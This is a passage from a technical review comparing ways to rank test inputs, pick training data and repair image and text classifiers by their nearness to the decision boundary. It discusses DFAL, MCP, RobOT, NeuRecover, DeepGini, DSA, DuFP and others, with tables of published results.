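Rahman and Eisty's own method trains a small imitation of the tested model, makes many randomly altered versions of it, and ranks inputs by how many versions change their answer. It does not measure distance to the decision boundary. The method beat random selection in 16 of 24 experiments, but its average gain was lower (8.8 points against 11.7) because three of its selections made the model much worse. Some of the published error-finding rates exceed 100%, which is impossible, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

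### DFAL

Ducoffe and Precioso designed DFAL (DeepFool Active Learning) to label images near the boundary of a deep network. Active learning means alternating between training a model and choosing which inputs to label next. DFAL repeats these steps until the labelling budget runs out:

1. Train the network on the labelled images.
2. Draw a random pool of unlabelled images.
3. Run DeepFool on each image in the pool and record the Euclidean length of its perturbation.
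4. Ask an annotator to label the images with the smallest perturbations.
5. Add these images to the training set, along with the perturbed copy of each one under the same label.

Each label therefore adds two training images. Ducoffe and Precioso expected the copies to make the network less sensitive to small changes.

They tested DFAL on MNIST, on Shoe-Bag (about 185,000 colour photographs of shoes and handbags) and on Quick-Draw (about 445,000 doodles of cats, faces, angels and dolphins). They trained two convolutional networks, LeNet5 and the deeper VGG8, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after 1,000 labels. "Uncertainty" selects the images with the highest softmax entropy, and core-set selects images that together cover the pool as evenly as possible in the network's feature space.

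| Dataset | Network | DFAL | Core-set | Uncertainty | Random | All training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 98.02 | 98.03 | 96.41 | 95.31 | 99.04 |
| MNIST | VGG8 | 98.59 | 97.88 | 94.60 | 94.46 | 98.98 |
| Shoe-Bag | LeNet5 | 99.10 | 99.25 | 98.98 | 98.07 | 99.70 |
| Shoe-Bag | VGG8 | 99.50 | 99.12 | 83.75 | 97.08 | 99.50 |
| Quick-Draw | LeNet5 | 91.09 | 90.53 | 89.09 | 89.42 | 95.46 |
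| Quick-Draw | VGG8 | 93.91 | 92.62 | 91.03 | 89.94 | 96.75 |

DFAL beat random selection by 1.0 to 4.1 points in all six cases and beat core-set in four. On MNIST and Quick-Draw, its lead over uncertainty selection was largest at the start. After 100 labels on MNIST with LeNet5, DFAL reached 83%, random selection 78% and uncertainty selection 58%. Of the three other baselines Ducoffe and Precioso ran, only CEAL beat DFAL at 1,000 labels, by 0.02 points on Shoe-Bag with each network. CEAL adds images that the model classifies confidently to the training set, using the model's predictions as labels.

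On MNIST, DFAL needed about 1,000 to 1,200 labels to come within half a point of the accuracy the network reached with all 60,000, while core-set needed about 1,300 to 1,800. On Shoe-Bag, core-set needed fewer labels than DFAL. DFAL took about two minutes to choose ten images from a pool of 800, and core-set took 13 to 15.

The published accuracies almost never fall as labels are added, and some stay identical to two decimal places from 500 labels to 1,000. Most are probably the best accuracy reached up to each budget rather than the accuracy at that budget.

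A team may later replace the network that chose the images. To test whether the images would still be useful, Ducoffe and Precioso trained each network on the 1,000 images chosen for the other. DFAL's choices still beat random selection in five of six cases. The exception was LeNet5 trained on Quick-Draw images chosen for VGG8, where DFAL was 0.2 points behind.

### Whether the perturbed copy keeps its label

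Ducoffe and Precioso state that the copies cannot corrupt the training set because an adversarial example shares the original's label by definition. But DeepFool only makes sure that the model's prediction changes. The true class may change too, as the number line shows:

| Input | True class of input | Copy, just across the model's boundary | Label DFAL gives the copy | True class of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
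| 5.5 | upper | 5.296 | upper | upper |
| 5.1 | upper | 5.304 | upper | upper |
| 4.9 | lower | 5.308 | lower | upper |

The copy of 5.5 is useful because it belongs to the upper class but the model would assign it to the lower one. The copy of 4.9 has the wrong label because the true boundary lies between the input and its copy. Choosing the smallest perturbations makes wrong labels less likely, but a more accurate model makes them more likely. If the model's boundary were exactly at 5, every copy would have the wrong label.

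Photographs differ from this example because a tiny change to many pixels can move an image across the model's boundary without altering what a person sees. Altered copies of clear images should therefore usually keep their labels. The risk of a wrong label is greater for images that are already ambiguous, and ranking by distance tends to place these first. Rahman and Eisty warn that altered images near the boundary can be hard even for human annotators to classify.

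Ducoffe and Precioso did not ask people to check the copies. DFAL's accuracy of more than 98% on MNIST suggests that wrong labels were rare or did little harm on that dataset. They also did not test random selection with perturbed copies added, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing fragile images and how much from training on twice as many images.

### Spreading the labels over several boundaries

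DFAL scores each image separately, so it can select many images for labelling from which the network learns the same thing. Ducoffe and Precioso suggest that this is why core-set sometimes does better, and propose choosing more varied images.

*Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) introduces MCP, one of the baselines in the TestRank experiments. MCP groups inputs by their two most probable classes, ranks each group by the ratio of those two probabilities, and takes the same number from each group so that a single difficult pair, such as cats and dogs, cannot use up most of the budget. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a budget of 90 images would allow two per pair. In tests with three models and 33 simulated testing contexts, retraining on inputs selected by MCP improved the models significantly more than retraining on those selected by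 the baselines.

The rule does not prevent duplicates within a group, because two nearly identical photographs of a cat could both rank highly. It also uses labels on pairs of classes that the model rarely confuses. MCP uses probabilities instead of distances, but DeepFool identifies the class on the other side of the nearest boundary it finds, so a team could use distances to group inputs in the same way.

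*Robust Active Learning* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compared DFAL and MCP with eight other methods and random selection. It left out DFAL's perturbed copies, so the results show the effect of selection alone. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Margin" selects the images with the smallest difference between the two highest probabilities.

| Dataset | Network | Labels | Random | DFAL | Margin | MCP |
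|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 5,000 | 98.84 | 99.45 | 99.63 | 99.54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 6,000 | 85.73 | 87.73 | 87.86 | 87.55 |
| SVHN | VGG8 | 10,000 | 87.53 | 90.61 | 90.95 | 90.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 25,000 | 91.09 | 93.25 | 93.09 | 92.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 25,000 | 92.23 | 94.36 | 94.51 | 94.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 25,000 | 92.27 | 94.38 | 94.53 | 94.05 |

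DFAL beat random selection by an average of 2.0 points, which supports labelling near the boundary even without the copies. But the margin did slightly better than DFAL on five of the six networks, so running DeepFool had no advantage over comparing two probabilities, which takes much less computation. MCP did worse than the margin on all six. Redundant choices may have mattered less here because the budgets were large, reaching half of the training images for CIFAR-10.

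### When the aim is robustness

The networks in the table above are accurate on ordinary images, but none had a robust accuracy above 0.2% against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Guo and colleagues therefore combined active learning with adversarial training. At each stage they selected and labelled new images, perturbed all the labelled images with PGD, and trained on the perturbed versions instead of the originals.

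This reversed the result for robust accuracy. The figures below are percentages at the final stage. Guo and colleagues developed the DRE method after seeing the other results.

| Dataset | Network | Random | DFAL | Margin | MCP | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 63.85 | 52.45 | 53.80 | 51.71 | 67.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 31.90 | 18.11 | 18.36 | 19.02 | 33.79 |
| SVHN | VGG8 | 28.17 | 23.15 | 21.37 | 22.31 | 29.81 |
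| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 35.70 | 35.48 | 31.40 | 30.73 | 35.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 37.38 | 36.91 | 33.65 | 33.35 | 38.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 36.75 | 33.74 | 33.24 | 34.14 | 37.86 |

Random selection beat all ten existing methods on every network. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the existing methods' bias towards unusual images, whereas a random sample resembles the whole pool. On SVHN, robust accuracy tended to be lower when the entropy of the selected images differed more from that of the pool (average correlation −0.65).

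DRE removes this bias by dividing the pool into 50 bands of softmax entropy and sampling at random from each, so the selection has the same mix of easy and difficult images as the pool. It is essentially a more even form of random selection, and it beat plain random selection by 1.1 to 3.8 points on five of the six networks.

Guo and colleagues also retrained networks already trained on the full training set, adding perturbed versions of a few selected test images. These results are less informative about selection. With at most 100 added images, the accuracy of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.5% to between 75% and 77% with every selection method. The rise probably came from the additional training, since so few images are unlikely to have caused it. Robust accuracy after retraining differed by less than one point between the methods.

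### RobOT's loss measures

*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) generates many altered versions of each labelled image and selects which ones to use in retraining for robustness. Each version keeps the original's label, so the selection saves training time rather than annotators' time.

The zero-order loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the altered image, −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. An image that has barely crossed a boundary between two classes has a p of about 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. An image that the model confidently misclassifies, with a p of 0.01, has a loss of about 4.6. Wang and colleagues expect high-loss images to be more useful because adversarial training also relies on perturbations that raise the loss.

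Some originals allow a much higher loss than others, so comparing losses across originals can mislead. The first-order loss instead estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, it is

ε × (sum of the gradient's absolute values) − (change made so far) · (gradient)

Suppose ε is 0.1, the gradient of the loss is (3, −4), and the image has so far changed by (0.1, −0.05). The first-order loss is 0.1 × 7 − (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. The first pixel has reached its limit, but the second can still move by 0.05. That move would raise the loss by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and reduce the first-order loss to zero.

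A low value is meant to identify an image whose loss has peaked, but it can also occur when the loss is low and the model is so confident in the true class that the gradient vanishes. For the Euclidean norm, Wang and colleagues give the formula as only ε times the length of the gradient. This must be a mistake, because it omits the change already made to the image and gives a high value to an image that has already been changed by the full ε.

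Wang and colleagues select images in two ways. One divides the range of first-order losses into equal sections and draws the same number of images at random from each. The other takes half of its images from the top of the range and half from the bottom. Using 1% to 10% of the altered images, these selections improved robust accuracy by 30% to 85% more on average than DeepGini's, depending on the method used to generate the images. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other three datasets.

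DeepGini tends to select images that have barely crossed the boundary, and these have a low loss. Both of Wang and colleagues' selections cover a wider range, so the results are consistent with Guo and colleagues' evidence in favour of variety. However, Wang and colleagues did not compare their selections with random selection, a strong baseline for robustness.

### Fragile inputs and data quality

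*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) offers another explanation for why images near the boundary make poor training data for robustness. Dong, Liu and Shang recorded how often the network correctly classified the perturbed version of each training image during adversarial training. They ranked the images by this frequency, averaged the rankings from ten training runs, and called the images with low frequencies low-quality.

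Low-quality images tended to have small minimum perturbations. This link holds partly by construction, because an attack of limited size is more likely to succeed when the boundary is close. Dong and colleagues inspected some of these images and found that many looked ambiguous or fit their labels poorly, though few were simply mislabelled. People could not easily identify the images after perturbation.

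Dong and colleagues then removed images from the training set, either at random or starting with the lowest quality, and trained new networks. Removing random images quickly reduced robust accuracy. But removing the lowest-quality 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet lowered it by less than one percentage point. Removing a smaller share sometimes raised robust accuracy. It also reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared when they removed about 30% of the images.

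Removing the lowest-quality 20% of images helped small networks most and eventually harmed robustness in large ones. Larger networks may be able to learn from images that smaller ones cannot fit.

With ordinary training, by contrast, a network trained on the low-quality half of CIFAR-10 classified unaltered test images more accurately than one trained on the high-quality half. This matches Guo and colleagues' finding that images near the boundary were better than random ones for ordinary accuracy but worse for robustness. A team therefore has to decide whether it wants accuracy or robustness before using distance to choose training data.

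### Repair by editing weights

Retraining can change every weight in a network. Repair tools try to correct particular mistakes by changing only a few. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, do this with a constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a list of conditions. To repair the last layer for one class, their tool takes these steps:

1. Take some inputs of that class that the network gets wrong and some inputs that it gets right.
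2. Find the weights that carry larger values for the wrong predictions than for the correct ones.
3. Treat the change to each of these weights as an unknown.
4. Find changes that correct the wrong predictions and leave the correct ones as they are.

The tool repeats this for every class and combines the results. It can also repair an earlier layer, in which case the conditions require the neurons to switch on and off in the pattern typical of correct predictions for the class.

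In one of Usman and colleagues' examples, a small network gives an input scores of 5.905 for the first class and 5.625 for the second, so it misclassifies the input, which belongs to the second class. A neuron with a value of 3.2 feeds into the second score through a weight of 1.5. Raising the weight to 1.6 adds 0.32 to that score, bringing it to 5.945 and correcting the classification. The weight had to rise by more than the gap between the scores divided by the neuron's value, which is 0.28/3.2, or about 0.09.

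The example shows how nearness to the boundary could matter for repair. A wrong prediction with a small logit gap needs only a small edit, but that edit affects every other input that activates the neuron. Correct predictions with small logit gaps are most at risk. If the neuron has a value of 3 for a correct prediction where the first class leads by 0.2, the edit adds 0.3 to the second class's score and makes the prediction wrong.

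Usman and colleagues chose inputs without ranking them by distance or logit gap. For the last layer, they randomly chose only five misclassified and five correctly classified inputs per class, because the solver often found no solution with more. For earlier layers, they used all the misclassified inputs whose neuron activity matched a pattern typical of errors, and a random sample of the correctly classified inputs whose activity matched the pattern for correct predictions.

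Their repairs raised ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The largest gain was on an MNIST network whose training data had been sabotaged so that it classified almost any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Repair raised accuracy on digits with the square from 10% to 56% and lowered accuracy on normal digits by 3.1 points. On another MNIST network, it raised accuracy on adversarial digits from 28% to 39%, with a similar loss on normal digits. Including more correctly classified normal digits in the conditions reduced this loss but also weakened the repair. These are the best results among several ways of combining the repairs, chosen by their test accuracy, so a team should expect somewhat smaller gains.

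### How many correct predictions a repair breaks

Arachne, another repair tool, replaces the constraint solver with a search. It finds last-layer weights that strongly affect the wrong predictions, tries many new values for them, and keeps the values that correct the most errors while preserving a random sample of correct predictions. *NEURECOVER* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) points out that Arachne ignores correct predictions when it chooses the weights, so it may choose weights that many correct predictions depend on.

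Their own tool, NeuRecover, uses the training history to avoid this. It compares the network with a saved version from one epoch earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and finds inputs whose predictions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It then edits only weights that changed a lot, strongly affect the inputs that became wrong, and do not strongly affect those that became right. An input whose prediction changed in the last epoch is probably close to the boundary, so NeuRecover may tend to select fragile errors without measuring distance. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the misclassified test inputs had been classified correctly one epoch earlier.

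Tokui and colleagues use nearness to the boundary more directly when they choose which correct predictions to protect. They take the ones with the largest squared error in the output probabilities, assuming that these are closest to the boundary and that protecting them will also protect the rest. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the weight edit above, but the effect of this selection is unknown because they do not publish a separate comparison with random sampling.

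They compared NeuRecover with retraining on the additional data and with Arachne, which they reimplemented because its code was not public. The table converts their rates into the number of predictions fixed and broken among 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and network | Errors before | NeuRecover: fixed / broken | Arachne: fixed / broken | Retraining: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer network | 2,542 | 152 / 371 | 331 / 1,039 | 970 / 825 |
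| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1,912 | 320 / 330 | 209 / 308 | 692 / 409 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 1,615 | 120 / 129 | 424 / 1,721 | 318 / 186 |

Both repair tools broke more predictions than they fixed in all three cases, and only retraining improved accuracy. When most predictions are already correct, breaking even a small share of them can outweigh the repairs. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, NeuRecover fixed 17% of the wrong predictions and broke only 4% of the correct ones, yet accuracy fell slightly.

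NeuRecover is more useful when every newly broken prediction is a serious problem, for example because engineers have to investigate each failure of a safety-critical system. Tokui and colleagues tested this by trying to correct only the cats that VGG16 had mistaken for dogs. Retraining fixed about 59 of these 339 errors and broke about 400 correct predictions across all classes. NeuRecover fixed about 16 and broke about 40.

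## How distance compares with other ranking criteria

Estimating an input's distance to the decision boundary requires at least one gradient computation, and often a search. Other rankings use the model's output probabilities, its training data, altered copies of the model, or copies saved during training. Ranking by distance is worth the computation only if it finds errors that these rankings miss or picks better inputs for retraining.

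### Scores from the output probabilities

The cheapest scores need one forward pass and use only the probabilities of the classes:

- **Softmax confidence** is the largest probability. The lowest values go first.
- **Margin** is the difference between the two largest probabilities. The smallest values go first.
- **Entropy** is −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. The highest values go first.
- **DeepGini** is 1 − Σ p². The highest values go first.

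Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) introduced *DeepGini*, which scores an input by the chance that two class labels drawn at random according to the model's probabilities would differ. The score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Feng and colleagues reason that a network is more likely to be wrong when it gives several classes similar probabilities. They add that testers do not need to see inside the network, so its owner can keep the details private.

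DeepGini is not a distance, as two outputs of a three-class model show:

| Output | Softmax confidence | Margin | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| B: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

Two classes tie for the highest probability in A, so A is on the decision boundary and its distance is zero. DeepGini and entropy still rank B first because B's probability is spread over three classes. Softmax confidence ranks A ahead of B, but it would rank an output of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) ahead of A. Only the margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities, always ranks a tie first, but it does not measure how quickly that gap closes as the input changes.

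With two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller one, so all four scores give the same order.

### The 2022 replication

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with rankings based on neuron activations, but not with softmax confidence or entropy. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) included these simpler scores in a comparison of 39 rankings. The comparison used MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDb film reviews labelled positive or negative. Each task had an ordinary test set and one with added corrupted inputs. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models per task to average out random variation between training runs. Including retrained models, they trained 32,200 in all.

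The table gives APFD, for which random order scores 50. MC-Dropout runs the network 200 times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary. DSA is the distance-based surprise score from the earlier tests with ambiguous images.

| Score | MNIST | MNIST, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | IMDb | Average of all eight sets | Time for MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 78.4 | 1 s |
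| Margin | 98.2 | 88.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2 | 87.3 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 78.4 | 1 s |
| MC-Dropout | 97.4 | 90.6 | – | 60.4 | – | 221 s |
| DSA | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 70.1 | 1,060 s |

DeepGini beat the activation-based rankings, as Feng and colleagues had found, but had no significant advantage over softmax confidence. The margin, the closest of the four to a measure of distance to the boundary, did no better than the others.

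Weiss and Tonella also retrained the models on the inputs that each ranking put first. The gains over random selection were small. DeepGini's gain ranged from 0.07 percentage points on ordinary digits to 1.30 on the clothing set with corrupted images. DSA did not differ significantly from the confidence scores after retraining, although it had been much worse at finding errors.

The replication used corrupted inputs because Feng and colleagues had used adversarial ones, on which DeepGini scored above 98 for MNIST. Weiss and Tonella object that most attacks make only the smallest change that flips the prediction, so the original class keeps a high probability and DeepGini can easily detect the image. Testing boundary distance on such images would be unfair in the same way, since an attack that stops just across the boundary always produces a fragile input.

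### Surprise adequacy and distance to training data

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. The likelihood-based version, LSA, estimates how densely the training activations are packed around the input's own. DSA has three steps:

1. Find the nearest training input in the predicted class, and measure its distance from the test input in activation space.
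2. From that training input, measure the distance to the nearest training input of any other class.
3. Divide the first distance by the second.

Suppose a model predicts "cat" for an image whose nearest training cat is 2 units away, and that cat is 4 units from the nearest training image of another class. The image's distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is 2/4, or 0.5. An image 6 units from the same cat would have a DSA of 1.5. A high DSA can mean that the image lies towards another class or that it is far from all the training data. Ranking by boundary distance prioritises the second kind of image only if it is also close to the boundary.

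DSA needs access to the network's activations and the training set, and it compares each test input with every stored training input. For MNIST, Weiss and Tonella calculate that a fast implementation could use more than 98 GB of memory. Comparing with only a sample of the training data reduces time and memory. A variant of LSA that stores only the average and spread of the activations for each class took 60 seconds, compared with 1,060 for DSA, but scored slightly lower.

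DATIS gives a test input high priority when few of its nearest training inputs have labels that support the predicted class, as Srinivasan and Raphael (2026) explain in *RiskBlend*. A second stage skips inputs that closely resemble ones already chosen, to avoid finding the same fault repeatedly.

Li and colleagues tested the first stage alone, because the second does not produce a complete ranking. The first stage beat DeepGini on only four of 18 test sets. Its best result was on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, where its APFD was 95.7, compared with 90.7 for DeepGini. On house numbers, its APFD was 81.8, compared with 88.7 for DeepGini.

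Neither DSA nor DATIS can detect an error when the input looks like a typical training example of the wrong class. The upside-down 6 from the earlier example would have normal nines as neighbours, so both methods would rate the prediction "9" as safe.

### Mutation and learned rankers

PRIMA measures how predictions change across altered versions of the input and the model, called mutants. On the number line, where the model's boundary is at 5.3, the prediction for an input at 5.4 changes if the input moves down by 0.2 or the boundary moves up by 0.2. Neither alteration changes the prediction for an input at 8. The number of changed predictions therefore depends partly on distance to the boundary and partly on which alterations PRIMA tries. A distance search instead looks for the smallest change in any allowed direction that alters the prediction.

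PRIMA learns from labelled inputs which patterns of change go with errors, rather than ranking by this count alone. EffiMAP also perturbs the model and the input, and ranks inputs by how much the output changes. Liu and colleagues tested EffiMAP on ten image models, where its average RAUC was 0.856, compared with 0.916 for DeepGini.

MLPrior adapts the mutation approach to tabular data. It trains a ranker to estimate the chance that a prediction is wrong, using the input's original features, how the prediction responds when the input or model is altered, and how near the input is to the boundary. VRank, for video classifiers, and PriCod, for compressed networks, also train a ranker on features meant to reflect nearness to the boundary. TestRank, which learns from labelled neighbours, belongs to the same family.

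A learned ranker can give nearness to the boundary more weight for some inputs than for others, which a plain distance ranking cannot do. But it needs labelled errors to learn from, and it may miss kinds of error that are absent from those examples. Its performance can also depend on the test data. Liu and colleagues found that TDPR, a ranker that learns from how each prediction changed during training, had a slightly lower average RAUC than DeepGini on ordinary inputs (0.875 against 0.883) but a much higher one on adversarial images (0.946 against 0.895). Training the ranker took up to 2.2 hours.

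### The 2026 benchmark: finding errors

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, in 1,640 scenarios. They used MNIST digits, IMDb reviews, Android apps labelled as harmful or harmless, and road images for which a model predicts a steering angle. Each method selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs.

The table shows averages for the classification tasks, where the average selection was 125 inputs. KMNC divides the usual range of each neuron's output into sections and selects inputs to cover as many sections as possible. Geometric diversity selects inputs with varied features.

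| Method | Errors found | Clusters of errors | Error in estimated accuracy | Accuracy gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 105 | 10.2 | 73.1 points | −0.3 points |
| DeepGini | 59 | 6.9 | 35.9 points | 3.6 points |
| Entropy | 59 | 7.1 | 35.5 points | 3.7 points |
| KMNC | 14 | 2.2 | 6.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.7 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Random | 16 | 2.7 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points (all tasks) |

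DSA found the most errors by far, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for this purpose. Other studies disagree:

| Study | Measure | DSA | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and Tonella | APFD, average of 8 test sets | 70.1 | 78.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Share of the possible errors found, original data | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | RAUC, average of 14 models | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Errors among 125 inputs | 105 | 59 |

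Some of the benchmark's figures for DSA are surprisingly high. One film-review model was 87% accurate, yet it had misclassified 123 of the 125 reviews that DSA selected. With only two classes, reversing the model's answers on those reviews would make 98% of them correct without any labelling. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the error rate in a confidence ranking cannot be much more than 50%, even at the top of the list. DeepGini, which ranks by confidence, found 55%.

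On Android apps from 2019, the classifier got every app that DSA selected wrong, although it classified about 96% of the set correctly. One possible explanation is that the true labels leaked into the score, for example because the code measured distance to the true class instead of the predicted one. There is no direct evidence of this, but the figures need an independent check before a team relies on them to choose DSA.

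Liu and colleagues also measured RAUC over the first 500 inputs, and DSA was still slightly behind DeepGini on IMDb for both models, so the short selections do not explain the conflict.

Many errors can come from a few causes. Zhang and colleagues grouped errors with similar features into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. To check that this was reasonable, they retrained models on most of the errors in one cluster. Accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 16 to 32 points on other clusters.

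On the original film reviews, the errors DSA found usually fell into only two or three clusters. DAT, which combines uncertain inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones, found about a quarter as many errors, but these came from five to eight clusters. A distance ranking could also find errors from only a few clusters if many of the closest inputs lie along one stretch of the boundary.

The confidence scores and DSA require predicted classes, so they do not apply to the steering model. For that model, choosing the inputs that activate the most neurons worked best, finding an average of 66 errors among 125 inputs. An error was a steering angle wrong by more than a set number of degrees, and the average is over several such limits.

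### Estimating accuracy and guiding retraining

A selection that is good at finding errors gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy. If the model misclassifies 105 of 125 selected inputs, its accuracy on them is 16%, even when it is right about most of the pool. In the classification tasks, random selection gave the most accurate estimates, with an average error of 2.0 points. It beat four methods designed for estimating accuracy, including DeepEST, whose estimates were off by 22.7 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DeepEST selects too many errors because it uses DSA. A team that labels the inputs closest to the boundary would also underestimate accuracy and need a separate random sample to measure it.

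For retraining, KMNC had the largest average gain on classification tasks, but it was the slowest method in the benchmark. PACE, which selects representatives from clusters of inputs, came within 0.2 points of that gain in about a hundredth of the time.

These averages depend heavily on the adversarial test sets. Retraining a digit classifier on a random selection from such a set raised its accuracy by 38 points, but the gain on ordinary digits was only 1 to 4 points. In several other settings, retraining made the model worse regardless of how the inputs were chosen.

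DSA's average was negative mainly because of the Android apps, where accuracy fell by as much as 28 points. For these apps, Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining only on the selected inputs, and almost all the inputs DSA selected were errors. Without the Android results, DSA's average gain was 3.6 points and DeepGini's was 4.4.

The best method also changed with the labelling budget. Selecting inputs for variety, measured by the standard deviation of their features, gave the smallest gain with 50 labels (0.9 points) and the largest with 200 (4.8 points). A small set chosen for variety may contain too many unusual inputs, while a larger one can cover the pool.

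### Ambiguity combined with atypicality

None of the benchmark's 15 methods ranks inputs by minimum perturbation. MCP, which groups inputs by their two most probable classes, and DSA are both sensitive to how close an input is to the decision boundary, but neither measures how much the input itself must change to alter the prediction.

Li and colleagues come closer to a comparison on equal terms because they tested CertPri and PRIMA alongside confidence scores on the same models and data. They also introduced a method of their own, DuFP, which combines nearness to a rival class with distance from the training data:

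1. Take the features from the layer before the last and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. For every class, measure how far the test input is from its k-th nearest training input in that class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input.
3. Calculate an ambiguity score, which compares the probability of the strongest rival class with that of the predicted class, based on these densities.
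4. Calculate an atypicality score, which is high when the predicted class is sparse around the input.
5. Take logarithms, scale both scores to between 0 and 1, and add them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

Suppose the classes have equal numbers of training inputs. One test input is 0.30 from its predicted class and 0.33 from the nearest rival class, while another is 0.80 from its predicted class and 1.20 from the nearest rival. The first is more ambiguous because its two distances are almost equal. The second is more atypical because it is farther from its predicted class. DuFP can give high priority to both.

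The table shows APFD averaged over clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, the three datasets on which all of these methods ran.

| Method | Original images | Corrupted | Half adversarial | Time for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 85.7 | 72.8 | 62.7 | 11 s |
| Margin | 83.3 | 70.9 | 50.6 | 0.03 s |
| DeepGini | 83.2 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 0.03 s |
| CertPri | 81.3 | 68.9 | 50.0 | 16 min |
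| DATIS, first stage | 79.7 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 15 s |
| PRIMA | 79.3 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 48 min |

On original and corrupted images, CertPri, DATIS and PRIMA all did worse than the margin, which takes a fraction of a second to compute once the model has produced its outputs. On the adversarial sets, the confidence scores were no better than random order, probably because several of the attacks push images well into the wrong class. DuFP and PRIMA did better on these sets. An image can receive a confident prediction and still have unusual features, or be classified differently when PRIMA alters it.

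DuFP ranked first on 14 of 18 test sets and second on the other four. On original data, it beat DeepGini by an average of 2.4 points across six datasets, but by only 0.5 on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. Li and colleagues reduced the weight on atypicality to 0.01 for that dataset because each class has few training images in a feature space with many dimensions. DuFP worked best when it combined the ambiguity and atypicality scores, and ambiguity contributed more.

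The comparison does not include boundary distance. CertPri measures a different quantity, and DeepFool was only one of the attacks used to generate the adversarial images. The direct evidence comes from two narrower tests, which had mixed results. Yan and Weng compared distance with softmax confidence, and Guo and colleagues compared it with the margin. Neither test shows how distance would compare with DSA, PRIMA or DuFP.

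### Instability across training checkpoints

Liu and colleagues' method, NCIP, uses changes that occurred during training instead of making mutants. It needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after different epochs. The method is based on neural collapse, a pattern in which the last layer's weight vectors for the different classes spread out at nearly equal angles late in training.

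1. Take the last 90% of the checkpoints and measure how evenly the weight vectors are spread in each.
2. Start with the final model and repeatedly add the checkpoint whose measurement differs most from those already chosen, until there are 30.
3. For each test input, compare every checkpoint's class probabilities with those of the final model. Add up the absolute differences, halve the sum, and average the results over the checkpoints.
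4. Put this average and 1 minus the final model's margin on a common scale, and add them.

If the final model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a checkpoint gives 0.6 and 0.4, the value for that checkpoint is 0.3.

Suppose training moved the boundary on the number line from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 5.3. An input at 5.4 changed class during training, so NCIP would rank it highly. The model gave the same wrong answer throughout training for an input at 9.2, in the region it never learned, so NCIP would rank that input low, as a distance ranking would.

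Over 14 combinations of dataset and model, NCIP had an average RAUC of 0.909, compared with 0.883 for DeepGini and 0.556 for random order. Over the first 500 inputs, the averages were 0.70 for NCIP and 0.65 for DeepGini. Much of the gain over DeepGini came from two transformer models for text, where RAUC was higher by 0.119 and 0.070. On the other 12 combinations, the average gain was less than 0.02.

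Liu and colleagues also tested how much each part of the score contributed. Instability alone had an average RAUC of 0.885, about the same as DeepGini. Selecting the checkpoints by their weight vectors raised it to 0.903. Adding the margin, which measures nearness to the final boundary, then raised it only to 0.909.

Selecting checkpoints took up to 5 minutes and only had to be done once. Ranking a test set then took between 5 seconds and 6 minutes. The main obstacle is that a team that buys or downloads a finished model rarely receives its checkpoints.

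### Blended signals after a model update

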